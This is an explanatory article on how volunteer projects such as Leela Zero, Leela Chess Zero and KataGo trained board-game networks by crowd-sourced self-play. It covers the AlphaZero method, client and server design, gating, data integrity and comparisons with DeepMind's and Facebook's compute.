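# Volunteer distributed training of AI models: crowd-sourced self-play, centralised computing and open release

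## Self-play training and why it was opened to volunteers

Volunteer distributed training uses computers owned by many unpaid contributors to train an AI model, while a central server collects their work and uses it to improve the model. The best-known models trained this way play board games. Since 2017 volunteers have trained Leela Zero and KataGo, which play Go, and Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), which plays chess. All three became stronger than any human player. They follow a method that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017. DeepMind published a description of the method but not the trained programs, so anyone who wanted their own copy of such a program had to repeat the training, and hardly anyone had enough computing power to do it alone.

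### A network that guides a search

Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, divides playing chess into searching (trying out moves and replies) and evaluating (judging a position without looking further). A program needs both, because a search can rarely run to the end of the game. For decades the strongest chess programs evaluated positions with formulas that experts wrote and tuned by hand, and compensated for these crude evaluations by searching quickly. Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, examined about 70 million positions per second.

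AlphaZero replaced the formulas with a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a position and returns two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy gives each possible move a probability, which is higher for more promising moves. The value is a number that estimates how the game will end for the player to move, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first, and the program's only knowledge of chess is the rules.

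Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to build a tree of positions that could arise from the current one. It does this in many small steps called playouts (DeepMind calls them simulations, and some projects count visits or nodes). Each playout starts at the current position and moves down the tree, choosing moves by a rule that favours those with a high policy, those that have led to high values so far, and those that earlier playouts have seldom tried. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position, runs the network on it once, and uses the resulting value to update the averages of all the moves along the path. The word "playout" comes from older Go programs, which finished the game with quick random moves to see who won. The newer programs skip that step, as the Leela Zero documentation notes in its first lines.

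Early playouts mostly follow the policy, while later ones follow the accumulated values. A move that looked attractive but has a strong reply therefore stops receiving playouts, and a move that the policy underrated receives more. After several hundred playouts, the distribution of visits is usually a better guide to the position than the policy alone. This depends on the values being roughly right, which they are not in a new random network. The first real information comes from positions where the game is over, because the rules determine the result.

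### One position, 800 playouts

AlphaZero ran 800 playouts for every move of its training games. In an invented example, White is to move, only three moves are worth considering, and the network values the position at +0.10, a slight edge for White.

| Move | Network's policy | Playouts | Share of playouts (new policy target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 200 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 520 | 0.65 |
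| C | 0.20 | 80 | 0.10 |

The network rated A highest, but the search exposed a problem with A, and most of the search was spent on B. The program picks its move at random, in proportion to each move's share of the search, so it will probably play B but may play A or C. This keeps the games varied, as does the random noise that AlphaZero added to the policy at the start of each search. In self-play, the program plays both sides to the end of the game, with a new search at each move. If White wins, the record of this position consists of the position itself, the shares 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10, and the result +1.

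Training compares the network's outputs with that record by means of a loss function, a number that is large when the outputs are far off:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's forecast of it; π(a) is the share of playouts that went to move a, and p(a) is the policy's probability for that move; θ stands for all the weights, and c is a small constant. The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. In the example it is (1 − 0.10)², or 0.81. The sum in the middle penalises a policy that differs from the playout shares. In the example it is about 1.12 (with natural logarithms), and its minimum, reached if the policy matches the shares exactly, is about 0.86. The last term discourages very large weights. The training program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the average loss over a batch of positions,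 then takes the next batch.

The network thus learns to give immediately the answer that it needed 800 playouts to find. The next search starts from this better policy, so the same number of playouts finds better moves, which become better training targets. The game results keep this process from being circular because they come from the rules rather than the network. However, a single result is a noisy label. White may have won the example game only because Black blundered thirty moves later, in which case +0.10 was a good estimate and the label +1 is misleading. Such accidents average out only over a great many games, and AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself.

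### Why the games cost so much and can be played anywhere

AlphaZero ran its network up to 800 times to produce each chess position in its training data. Learning from a position takes only one forward run and one backward run to work out the adjustments. Silver and colleagues trained their chess network on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, about 2.9 billion in all. If a game lasts a hundred moves, counting both sides, the 44 million self-play games contained about 4.4 billion positions, so each was used less than once on average. Self-play therefore takes hundreds of times as many runs of the network as learning does.

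The hardware shows the same imbalance. A GPU (graphics processing unit), the kind of chip found in gaming computers, was originally designed for drawing images, but it also suits neural networks because it performs thousands of multiplications at once. A TPU (tensor processing unit) is Google's own chip for neural networks. A GPU-year or TPU-year is the work one such chip does in a year. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to play AlphaZero's games and 64 to update the network, but the 64 were of a newer generation, so the chip counts overstate the gap. The ratio was lower in KataGo's last private run, in 2019 and 2020. Of about 46 GPUs, 40 played games, up to 4 trained the network, and 2 played test matches between new and old versions. These matches were used for gating, which means that a new network replaces the old one only if it wins enough games against it. AlphaGo Zero required a 55% win rate,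 and AlphaZero had no such test.

Self-play games suit strangers' computers because they do not depend on one another. To play one, a machine needs the rules, the search program and a copy of the current weights. It needs no contact with any other machine until the game is over, and then it has little to send. For each position, a Leela Zero training file records the stones on the board over the last eight moves, whose turn it is, the share of playouts given to each of 362 moves (one per point of the board and one for passing) and the result of the game. This takes up a few kilobytes of text before compression. A slow computer delivers fewer games, and an owner who closes the program loses only the game in progress.

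Updating the network is harder to divide among machines than self-play, because each step begins with the weights that the previous step produced. Machines that share the work have to exchange large quantities of numbers at every step, and one slow connection delays the rest. Data centres do this routinely, but it was not feasible over home internet connections for the game projects in 2017, so they updated their networks on a few central machines. These were enough because updating was a small part of the total computation.

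### Elo ratings

The projects measure their progress in Elo points, a rating scale from competitive chess. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, and it predicts the score. If player A is rated d points above player B, A's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a draw counts as half a point. Equal ratings predict a score of 50%, a 200-point lead predicts about 76%, and a 400-point lead predicts ten wins for every loss. (In the AlphaZero preprint, the formula has e where the 10 should be, which would make a 400-point lead worth fewer than three wins per loss.) For example, in Lc0's first weeks, Linscott (2018) reported in the forum thread *Announcing lczero* that a network trained overnight had beaten the previous best by 49 wins to 13 with 38 draws. That is 68 points out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of 131 Elo.

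Projects often rate their first, random network at zero and add up each new version's gain over the last. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022), which describes a variant of Leela Zero, notes that ratings based only on gating matches come out too high. According to KataGo's documentation, its ratings rest mainly on games among its own networks and may not carry over to other opponents. Ratings also depend on whether the two sides had equal numbers of playouts or equal time, since a large network needs longer for each playout. Two very strong chess programs draw most of their games, so a real difference in strength shows up as few points.

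### Code, data and weights

In this field, "open" can refer to code, data or weights. Open-source code is a program whose text anyone may read, change and pass on. Open data, for a self-play project, means the records of the training games. Open weights are the learned numbers, which anyone may download and run. Someone with the weights and a program that can load them has the finished player, but cannot redo or inspect the training. Someone with the data can train a new network without generating the games again, which is the step that takes the most computation. Someone with only the code has neither the finished player nor the training games. Leela Zero's developers explained in the program's notes that the repository contained the code but not the weights, and that the program could not play well without them.

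DeepMind released none of these with its 2017 papers. In *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, Tanksley and Wunsch (2019) think the company was entitled to withhold them, given their commercial value, but estimate that releasing the code and final weights would have cut the cost of reproducing the results by several orders of magnitude. DeepMind later published a reimplementation of AlphaZero in OpenSpiel, its software collection for research on games, long after the volunteers had written their own. Birchfield pointed out the release to other chess programmers in *Deepmind releases AlphaZero code*.

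### How the projects began

Volunteers had lent their computers to science well before this. SETI@home, which the University of California, Berkeley, started in 1999, had home computers search radio-telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations, and Folding@home, which began at Stanford University in 2000, had them simulate how proteins fold. In both, a server divides a huge calculation into pieces that volunteers' machines can work on separately. Self-play training is more complicated because, unlike SETI@home's recordings, the games don't exist beforehand. Volunteers generate them with a network trained on earlier games, so the server has to keep sending out new versions of it.

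Tanksley and Wunsch explain why the copying started with AlphaGo Zero rather than the original AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The original learned from hundreds of thousands of games by strong human players, which outsiders found hard to collect. AlphaGo Zero needed only the rules and a great deal of computing, and volunteers could supply the computing.

The AlphaGo Zero paper appeared in October 2017. On 25 October the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, a reconstruction of the system from the published description. He and the other developers estimated that recomputing DeepMind's weights would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, and gave this as a reason for making the effort public. Because the games are independent, 1,700 such machines would in principle need about one year, and the developers expected to save more time by starting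 on a smaller scale. Volunteers installed a small client program that fetched the current network, played games in the background and uploaded them. The run ended on 15 February 2021, according to Pasqualini and colleagues.

After DeepMind's preprint of December 2017 extended the method to chess, Gary Linscott, a co-author of Stockfish, adapted Pascutto's program to the game and announced the result, Lc0, in January 2018. He already had experience with volunteer computing. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* article credits him with Fishtest, the system that Stockfish's developers use to test changes on volunteers' machines. Tanksley and Wunsch observe that DeepMind's claims were easier to check in chess than in Go. Strong conventional chess engines were freely available as opponents, whereas in Go the only reliable yardstick outside DeepMind was human players, whom the new programs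 had surpassed.

David Wu began KataGo in 2019 as a research project on how to make self-play learn faster. He did three large training runs on rented or sponsored machines, some with support from the trading firm Jane Street. By the time the last one ended in June 2020, KataGo was already stronger than Leela Zero. Version 1.7.0, described in *KataGo v1.7 and other news* (2020), added the code for a community run that November, and the run opened to the public on 28 November. Its aim was to see how much stronger an already strong network could become. The run is still going, and in late 2026 KataGo's public counters showed that 1,520 users had uploaded about 106 million training games since it started, though only 62 had contributed in the latest week.

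## How volunteers' computers and the central server divide the work

In all three projects the organisers' machines do nearly everything except play the games, from handing out tasks to publishing new networks. This arrangement is cheap and works even when volunteers are unreliable, but the whole run depends on one server and the few people who maintain it.

### One game, from login to upload

Volunteers for Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) install *lczero-client*, an open-source program that communicates with the server and starts the Lc0 engine in self-play mode. The engine, which chess players also use for analysis, plays the games. The details below describe the code as of June 2025.

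On first use, the client prompts for a username and password and creates an account. It warns that it will store the password in plain text and that nobody can recover it. It then requests a task from the server, sending the username, the password and its own version number. It adds the computer's name and GPU type only if the volunteer has enabled this.

The server's reply specifies the type of task (a training game or a match between two networks), the engine settings, and the hash of the network to use. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if any part of the file changes. Because the settings come with every task, the developers can change the number of playouts or the amount of randomness for all volunteers at once, as long as the installed engines already support the new setting. The reply may also point to an opening book, a file of opening moves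 from which the games should start.

If the computer already has a network with the right hash, the client uses it. If not, it downloads the file, recomputes the hash and deletes the file if the hashes don't match, which catches damaged downloads. When a volunteer runs two clients on one machine, for example because it has two GPUs, one client downloads the network while the other waits for up to a minute.

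The engine now plays up to 32 games at a time by default on suitable Nvidia cards. A GPU evaluates a batch of positions in not much more time than a single one, and playing many games at once easily fills the batches. When a game ends, the engine writes its training data to a file. The client uploads this file with a list of the moves, the network number and the engine version, then deletes its own copy. To save time, the engine can resign a game that looks lost, but it plays some games to the end regardless. For these games, the client also reports how high the resignation threshold could have been without giving up a game that was not lost. The developers can use these reports to set the threshold.

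While the engine plays, the client contacts the server every 60 seconds. If the server specifies a different network, the client downloads it while the old games continue, then restarts the engine with the new weights and discards any unfinished games.

Leela Zero's procedure was similar but simpler. A volunteer started a program called AutoGTP, which connected to the server without any login.

### From games to a new network

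The server stores games before training on them. Leela Chess Zero's *lczero-training*, the code for the training step, works with archives of 10,000 games each, which anyone can download. Successive positions from one game differ by a single move and share the same result, so a batch made up of them would mostly teach the network about that game rather than chess in general. The training program therefore needs positions from many games in random order. KataGo's *Selfplay Training*, a guide for people doing their own runs, lists five programs that must run at the same time. One plays the games, the shuffler gathers and mixes the recent ones, and the other three train the network, convert it to a usable file and test it.

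The recent games used for training form a moving window, with the oldest games dropping out as new ones come in. Older games come from weaker networks, so their playout shares and results are worse guides for training. But a window of only the newest games contains so few that the network may learn accidents of those particular games. Pasqualini and colleagues, who trained a Go network on a 9×9 board with Leela Zero's procedure, played 2,000 games per cycle and enlarged the window in steps from 4 to 24, apparently counted in cycles. That would be 8,000 games at the start and 48,000 at the end. Enlarging the window makes sense because a new network improves very fast at first, making its early games obsolete within a few cycles, and more slowly later.

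Each position can also be used for training more than once. KataGo calls the record of one position a row, and its file names include the number of rows a run had produced and the number of training samples the network had seen. *KataGo Custom Fine-Tuned Model Release* (2025), a page about a privately adapted copy, mentions a network that had seen about 10.8 billion samples when the run had 5.3 billion rows. That is about two uses per row, more than in AlphaZero's chess run.

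### When a new network replaces the old one

When the training program produces a new network, the organisers have to decide whether volunteers should start using it. The three projects make this decision differently.

Leela Zero used gating. According to *leela-zero-server*, the documentation of its server program, only someone with the administrator's password could submit a network or request a match. The server then mixed match games into the volunteers' tasks. A match had 400 games by default, with 3,200 visits per move, and if the candidate did well enough, the server automatically made it the new best network. Administrators could also mark a match as a test, in which case the server did not promote the candidate.

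A gate with a pass mark of 55%, the figure AlphaGo Zero used, often rejects small improvements. A candidate must win 220 games out of 400, which corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo. A candidate that is 20 Elo stronger than the current network wins 211 or 212 games on average and passes only about one time in five. With a gain of 10 Elo, it passes about one time in twelve. A candidate of equal strength wins 200 games on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and passes by luck about once in 40 attempts. These lucky passes do less harm than the rejections, since the volunteers continue with an equally good network. After a rejection, the organisers can continue training from the candidate's weights, but in the meantime the volunteers keep playing with the weaker network.

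The test games also use computing power. Pasqualini and colleagues played 400 of them for every 2,000 training games and trained only on the latter, so one game in six produced no training data. But the test games gave them a clear signal for stopping, because they had decided in advance to end the run after 40 cycles without a promotion. This happened after 1.4 million games.

Like AlphaZero, Lc0 did not require a new network to pass a strength test before it was used, at least in the period that Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 training* describes. In October 2018, in a run called test 20, each update used a batch of 32,000 games. Every new network then went online with a self-play Elo, a quick estimate of its strength from games against other Lc0 networks. The estimate was crude. Between networks 21600 and 21900 it fell considerably, while tests against Stockfish and other engines showed steady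 or rising strength. *Lc0 training* advised contributors to ignore these fluctuations. More reliable tests were slower and depended on volunteers with time to run them, so a bad network could generate training games for a while before anyone was sure it was bad. Lc0 also assigns match games to volunteers, which Leela Chess Zero's FAQ describes as a way to measure progress. A comment in the client's code mentions failed promotions, so the server may be able to hold a network back in some runs.

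KataGo's public run separates the two functions. Volunteers' computers play rating games between networks alongside the training games, and the results feed into Elo ratings instead of deciding a single match. Because the ratings combine games against many opponents, one lucky match counts for less than it does under gating. When KataGo's counters showed 73.6 million training games, they showed 1.5 million rating games, about 2% as many.

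The projects' results can't show which method is best, because the projects differ in too many other ways, such as game, hardware and network size. The statistical argument supports frequent updates once a run is going well, because most gains are small. Gating is more useful when faulty updates are common, because it keeps them from reaching volunteers even if nobody notices the faults.

### How much data crosses the internet

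The network is by far the largest file a volunteer handles. Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* lists small networks at 30 to 40 MB and large ones at up to 190 MB. The adapted KataGo network mentioned above is about 331 MB, and the original should be about the same size, because adapting a network changes its weights but not how many there are.

Measured sizes for uploaded games are harder to find, but the size can be estimated from the format of Leela Zero's training data. At two to four kilobytes of text per position, a game of 200 moves is 400 to 800 kilobytes. The client compresses the file before sending it, and the file should compress very well because seven of the eight board states in each record also appear in the previous one. About 100 kilobytes per game is plausible, though the true figure could be two or three times higher or lower.

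| File | Size | Transfer time at 20 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Small Lc0 network | 30–40 MB | 12–16 seconds |
| Large Lc0 network | 190 MB | 76 seconds |
| KataGo network with 28 blocks | about 331 MB | about 2 minutes |
| One Leela Zero game | about 0.1 MB (estimate) | less than a tenth of a second |

These sizes imply very little traffic from the volunteers to the server. In *Leela Zero + AutoGTP for Windows released*, a forum thread from the project's early days, a user counted 288 clients that together finished 2,383 games an hour. At 100 kilobytes per game, they sent about 240 MB an hour, or roughly half a megabit per second, which a single household connection could have carried. Each client finished about eight games and sent less than a megabyte an hour.

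The server sends more data than it receives, because every active machine needs every new network. If 100 machines each download a 190 MB network file, the server sends 19 GB. To reduce the load on the main server program, Leela Zero's clients fetched networks directly from a folder that a separate web server could deliver faster, and Lc0's client has an option to download them from another address.

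A volunteer with a slow connection therefore loses little playing time. After a few minutes of downloading, the machine can play for hours, and with Lc0 it keeps playing during the download. However, the Lc0 client allows 300 seconds for any exchange with the server, so a 190 MB network needs a connection of at least five megabits per second. After three failed attempts, the client reports an error and starts over half a minute later.

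### Computers that drop out, and games that arrive late

Volunteers switch their computers off without warning. In SETI@home, every piece of a recording had to be analysed, so if a machine disappeared, the server had to give its piece to someone else. A self-play server doesn't have to reassign lost work, because it can use any 32,000 games from the current network. When a computer disappears, the next batch takes slightly longer to fill.

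If the connection breaks while Lc0's client is waiting for the server to confirm a game upload, the client tries up to three times in all, pausing for a few seconds between attempts. If it cannot reach the server in the first place, it drops the game and carries on. When ten checks for a new task fail in a row, which takes at least ten minutes, the client stops the engine and then tries to get a new task every 30 seconds.

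The remaining lost work comes from changes of network. Suppose that 100 machines are each playing 32 games when a new network appears. Lc0 then discards 3,200 unfinished games, which are half done on average, so the loss is equivalent to 1,600 full games, or 5% of a batch of 32,000. Slow machines lose a larger share of their work. A slow machine playing 32 games in parallel takes a long time to finish the first of them, and it contributes nothing if new networks appear more often than that. Its owner can reduce the number of parallel games. Long games are also slightly under-represented in the data, because they are more likely to be unfinished when a new network arrives.

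The alternative is to let each machine finish its games and accept the results late. Late games come from a slightly weaker network than the current one, but so do most games in the training window. With a window of 24 cycles, a game that is one cycle late is still newer than nearly all the others. If the gate's pass mark is the only guide, the previous network is about 35 Elo weaker and scores 45% against its successor, so its evaluations are still worth learning from. Late games become a serious problem only if a machine keeps using a network many versions old, or at the very start of a run, when a day-old game may already be out of date.

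### Errors and bad faith

An upload can be wrong because something on the volunteer's computer is broken or because the volunteer wants to harm the project. The projects have better defences against broken computers than against malicious volunteers.

The Lc0 client checks for faulty graphics drivers, which can produce wrong numbers without crashing. It does this on computers that run the engine through DirectX 12, a Windows interface for graphics cards, as many computers without Nvidia's software do. Before playing with a new network on such a machine, the client evaluates positions on both the graphics card and the main processor and compares the outputs. During play, the engine repeats the comparison for about one evaluation in 100,000, and the client shuts down if the outputs disagree. The test tolerates differences of up to 0.5, even though the value output ranges only from −1 to +1,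 so it detects gross failures but not small inaccuracies. The client skips this test for cards that use Nvidia's own software. It also refuses to start with certain engine settings, such as "random" and "trivial", which exist for testing and replace the network with a dummy.

Outdated software can also cause errors. If the server no longer accepts a client or engine version, the client displays a message and exits. An accompanying Linux script then downloads and builds the newest release automatically. Lc0's server can also reject unreleased development versions. KataGo directs people who compile the program themselves to its stable version and runs a separate test server for modified clients, which keeps experiments out of the real training data. Properly installed clients can cause problems too. KataGo collects bug reports from contributors, and version 1.16.2 included a fix to prevent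 biased data.

The clients' checks can't stop a dishonest volunteer, because the clients are open source and anyone can remove the checks that run on their own computer. Only checks on the server would help, and there is little public documentation of these. Leela Zero's is the most detailed. Its server sent a verification code with each self-play task, and the client had to return it with the game. The server also stored the hash of the network, a hash of the settings, the random seed and the IP address (the internet address from which the game came). The code tied a game to a task that the server had issued, but it did not prove that the client had carried out the search, so someone could return the right code with invented playout shares.

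In principle the organisers could replay a game from its seed and compare the results. Replaying every game would take as much computing as playing it, cancelling the benefit of using volunteers, so they could check only a sample. Even honestly played games might fail the check, because a search that runs on several processor threads does not always repeat itself exactly. The documentation of Leela Zero's server does not describe any replaying. *lczero tools*, a collection of utilities by an Lc0 enthusiast, includes "verification of training data correctness" in its list of uses, but does not mark it "done" like most of the items around it.

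The projects rely on knowing who sent which data. SAI, a later Go program based on Leela Zero and developed by Pasqualini's co-authors, requires an account. According to SAI's instructions, this lets the team trace and contact people who upload wrong data "for any reason", as had sometimes happened with Leela Zero. This remark is the clearest public record of bad data in any of these runs, but it doesn't include dates, the number of games or whether the uploads were deliberate.

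Lc0 and KataGo have accounts too, and both make contributions public. Visitors to Lc0's site can pick a name from the list of active users and look through that person's games. This makes it easy to find the source of strange games once someone has spotted them. It offers weak protection against a determined attacker, because Lc0's client creates an account for anyone who types in a new name and, by default, sends the password over an unencrypted connection. SAI's instructions recommend a password that the volunteer uses nowhere else.

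A small amount of bad data should do limited damage, because the network learns averages. If honest games from a position average +0.10 and 1% of the games arrive with the wrong winner, the average becomes +0.098, a far smaller error than ordinary blunders cause. Concentrated attacks would be more effective. Few honest games reach any particular rare position, so a volunteer who sends many false games through it could determine what the network learns there. Someone with many GPUs could also supply a large share of all games when there are only a few dozen active contributors, as KataGo has in a typical week.

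Gating adds another weak point, because volunteers also play the match games. A candidate as strong as the current network can expect 200 wins out of 400, and it needs 220. An attacker who falsified 20 results would give it an even chance of promotion. Promoting an equally strong candidate would do little harm, but the same method could repeatedly block good candidates. Leela Zero's server signed the settings of each match with a secret key, which prevented clients from altering the settings but not from lying about the winner. There is no public evidence that anyone tried this.

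Faults in the organisers' settings can do more damage than any single volunteer, because they affect every game. The ratings of Lc0's first long run began to behave strangely at network 253. According to Leela Chess Zero's wiki, the developers looked for the cause by changing parameters, generating new games and training on them again. This kind of investigation uses the same resources as the run itself.

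### When the centre fails or changes

Lc0's problems in 2026 show how much a volunteer run depends on its server. *Lc0 Status Update* (Jung, 2026), a developers' report reposted on a German chess forum on 25 April, describes interruptions to training since January. A storage server had gone offline during a data centre move. The developers had set up a replacement and started copying the files, but the copying had stopped at about 30%, and they did not know whether they could recover the rest. Volunteers could not make up for this with more GPUs. Their computers did not serve as a backup either, because the client deletes each training file after uploading it and, by default, removes networks more than four hours old.

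Folding@home had a similar experience when the University of Pennsylvania, which hosts part of its equipment, moved its computers to a new data centre. According to Folding@home's *Server move and brief outage*, the organisers had prepared by shifting the core server to Amazon's cloud service and starting new projects elsewhere. The move went well, but the data storage system then failed for reasons still unclear. Folding@home kept much of its work going because it had spread its servers over several institutions and a cloud provider.

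The Lc0 report also shows that only a few people run the central part of the system. It credits one contributor with doing much of the engine's development almost alone, and another had recently taken over the training infrastructure. The developers had rewritten the training software, which shows that they can replace the central part without involving volunteers.

Changing the client is much harder, because hundreds of people have to install the new version. The developers called this a painful task and had not released an incompatible update since 2021. This holds back the research, because they were considering new inputs and additional outputs for the network and a new format for the training data, and a format change generally requires all clients to change together. They planned to package the client in a container, a self-contained software bundle that updates itself. Volunteers would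 then no longer have to do anything, but they would run each new version without a chance to inspect the code first. Anyone who gained control of the update channel could run software on all their computers.

KataGo has instead chosen to cut off old clients, in May 2025 and again in 2026. In August 2026 it switched its self-play to transformers, the type of network that language models are based on. A client can only run the types of network that its engine supports, so a change like this eventually forces an upgrade. Volunteers had a few weeks to install the new version before KataGo stopped accepting older clients on 15 September.

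## How fast volunteers train compared with a tensor-processor cluster

Training runs that use the same total computing can take very different lengths of time. For example, 5,000 chips working for one day and 50 chips working for 100 days both do 5,000 chip-days of work, or 13.7 chip-years. Volunteer runs have lasted months or years, while DeepMind's lasted hours or days, mostly because DeepMind had more chips working at the same time. The volunteers' total computing is harder to work out, because nobody kept a record of which chips they had.

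### AlphaZero's hours and days

DeepMind trained separate networks for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, each time using 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the training games. In the 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues report that training took 9 hours and 44 million games for chess, 12 hours and 24 million games for shogi, and 34 hours and 21 million games for Go. Multiplying chips by hours gives about 5 TPU-years for chess, 7 for shogi and 19 for Go.

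Go needed the most computing because each move takes more computation. With 800 playouts each, a chess move took 40 milliseconds and a Go move took 200. The networks had the same architecture, but a network repeats its arithmetic at every position on the board, and a Go board has 361 points compared with a chessboard's 64 squares.

The published times are also consistent with each other. In 9 hours, 5,000 TPUs taking 40 milliseconds per move would play about 4 billion moves, or 92 for each of the 44 million games, which is a plausible length for a chess game, counting both sides' moves. Each TPU therefore finished a game every 3.7 seconds on average.

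DeepMind published two different training times for Go. The 2017 paper gave 34 hours, but *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), the peer-reviewed version published in *Science* in December 2018, gives 13 days. Yamashita (2019) compared the tables in the two papers in a message to a mailing list for Go programmers, *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, and asked whether the change was a misprint.

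| | Preprint, December 2017 | *Science*, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| TPUs playing games | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| TPUs updating the network | 64 | 16 |
| Chess | 9 hours, 44 million games | same |
| Shogi | 12 hours, 24 million games | same |
| Go | 34 hours, 21 million games | 13 days, 140 million games |
| Time to overtake AlphaGo Lee, the 2016 program | 8 hours | 30 hours |
| Self-play computing for Go | 19 TPU-years | 178 TPU-years |

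The 13 days reported in *Science* is probably not a misprint. In the preprint, AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours and 165,000 training steps. At that pace, 700,000 steps would take 34 hours. In *Science*, it did so after 30 hours and 74,000 steps, and 700,000 steps would take about 12 days. Each set of figures is consistent, so they seem to come from separate runs. *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the article (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), also gives 13 days and 30 hours. DeepMind had time for a second run, since VentureBeat (2018) reported that the journal accepted the paper only after months of revisions.

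The first run played 30 new games for every training step, and the second played 200. If those ratios held throughout, the first run overtook AlphaGo Lee after about 5 million games and the second after about 15 million. The second run therefore needed fewer steps but several times as much computing.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), which introduced KataGo, gives a figure of 41 TPU-years for the same run, equivalent to three days on 5,000 chips. Wu cites the *Science* article for a run of "several days", but the article's 13 days would make it 178 TPU-years, and the preprint's 34 hours would make it 19. Wu may have confused the run with that of AlphaGo Zero, whose smaller version DeepMind trained for three days and then used as AlphaZero's opponent. Wu does not explain the number, so it is safer to quote 19 or 178 and to name the run. The fiftyfold saving claimed for KataGo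 does not depend on this figure, because Wu measured it against a different program, ELF OpenGo.

### ELF OpenGo on 2,000 GPUs

ELF OpenGo is Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero for Go, and it ran on GPUs that anyone could buy. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, used 2,000 V100s, then Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, to play the games and 8 more to update the network. The run produced about 20 million games in 16 days, and the network reached superhuman strength after 9 days. The full run took 88 GPU-years. Wu counts 74 GPU-years, because the team took its final network after 1.29 million of the 1.5 million training steps.

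A GPU-year and a TPU-year are not the same amount of work. In *Science*, Silver and colleagues describe a first-generation TPU as roughly as fast at running a network as a Titan V, a desktop card related to the V100. The ELF team found a larger difference. Its V100s made about one move per second with 1,600 playouts, while DeepMind had reported 2.5 moves per second for a TPU with a network of the same size. By these two estimates, ELF's 74 GPU-years equal between 30 and 74 TPU-years, which is between the totals for AlphaZero's two Go runs.

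To get even this speed, Tian and colleagues had to play 32 games at once on every GPU to fill its batches, so the cluster had about 64,000 games in progress at any time. A game took on the order of an hour, and the training machine published a new network every 10 to 15 minutes, so four to six newer networks had usually appeared by the time a game ended. A data centre that plays tens of thousands of games in parallel therefore gets games from outdated networks, as volunteer projects do because some of their machines are slow.

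Tian and colleagues compared two ways of handling the arrival of a new network. In AlphaGo Zero's procedure, every machine abandons its current games when a new network arrives. AlphaZero's procedure has no test matches and lets the machines play on. The team trained a small network for 12 hours with each procedure, and the one trained AlphaZero's way won all 100 games between them. They attribute the result mainly to higher throughput, because the same hardware produces more without the interruptions.

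The team also found a limit on how fast the network can learn from a given supply of games. Their run produced about 13 new games for each training step. When the ratio fell well below 10, training suffered, probably because the network saw the same games too often and overfitted to them. More training machines would have lowered the ratio, so the team trained on a single machine with 8 GPUs. To finish sooner, they would have needed more GPUs playing games.

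### What volunteers managed in the same terms

The same limit applies to Lc0, which can train only as fast as volunteers supply games. AlphaZero played 63 chess games per training step, so a faster training server would soon run out of new games.

If volunteers send Lc0 a million games a day, they need 44 days to produce the 44 million games that AlphaZero played in nine hours, about 117 times as long. Each of DeepMind's TPUs finished chess games at a rate of about 23,500 a day, so about 43 TPUs, or 43 Titan V cards running day and night, would produce a million games a day. If most volunteers' cards are slower and run only in the evening, the project needs several hundred of them.

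Lc0 began in January 2018 and had passed its 67 millionth training game by October, an average of about 250,000 a day. A million a day would have been a very good rate in that first year. According to Leela Chess Zero, the first 15 million games came from development and early tests. The next 52 million trained the first series of strong networks, called test 10, whose quality levelled off in late August. Test 10 took months and used somewhat more games than AlphaZero's 44 million. The project told new contributors that people expected training to take hours because of the AlphaZero paper and its "huge hardware".

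Leela Zero took even longer, from October 2017 to February 2021. The only recorded rate for its early days is the forum user's count of 2,383 games an hour, or about 57,000 a day. ELF OpenGo averaged 1.25 million a day.

| Run | Who played the games | Duration | Games | Games per day | Self-play computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess (2017) | 5,000 TPUs | 9 hours | 44 million | 117 million | 5 TPU-years |
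| AlphaZero, Go (2017 preprint) | 5,000 TPUs | 34 hours | 21 million | 15 million | 19 TPU-years |
| AlphaZero, Go (2018 article) | 5,000 TPUs | 13 days | 140 million | 11 million | 178 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo, Go | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 16 days | 20 million | 1.25 million | 88 GPU-years (74 to the final network) |
| Lc0 test 10, chess (2018) | volunteers | months | 52 million | about 250,000 (project average) | unknown |
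| Leela Zero, Go (2017–2021) | volunteers | 3 years, 4 months | – | 57,000 (early count) | unknown |
| KataGo public run, Go (since 2020) | volunteers | 6 years so far | 106 million | 49,000 | unknown |

In 2018, DeepMind's chess cluster played several hundred times as many games per day as Lc0's volunteers. The table is a much weaker guide to how much computing the volunteers' machines did, because the amount needed per game can vary widely.

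### Why a game is not a fixed amount of work

Most of the computation in a game goes into running the network, so the total depends on the number of moves, the number of playouts per move and the size of the network. ELF OpenGo used 1,600 playouts per move and AlphaZero used 800. With the same network, one ELF OpenGo game took about as much computation as two AlphaZero games of the same length.

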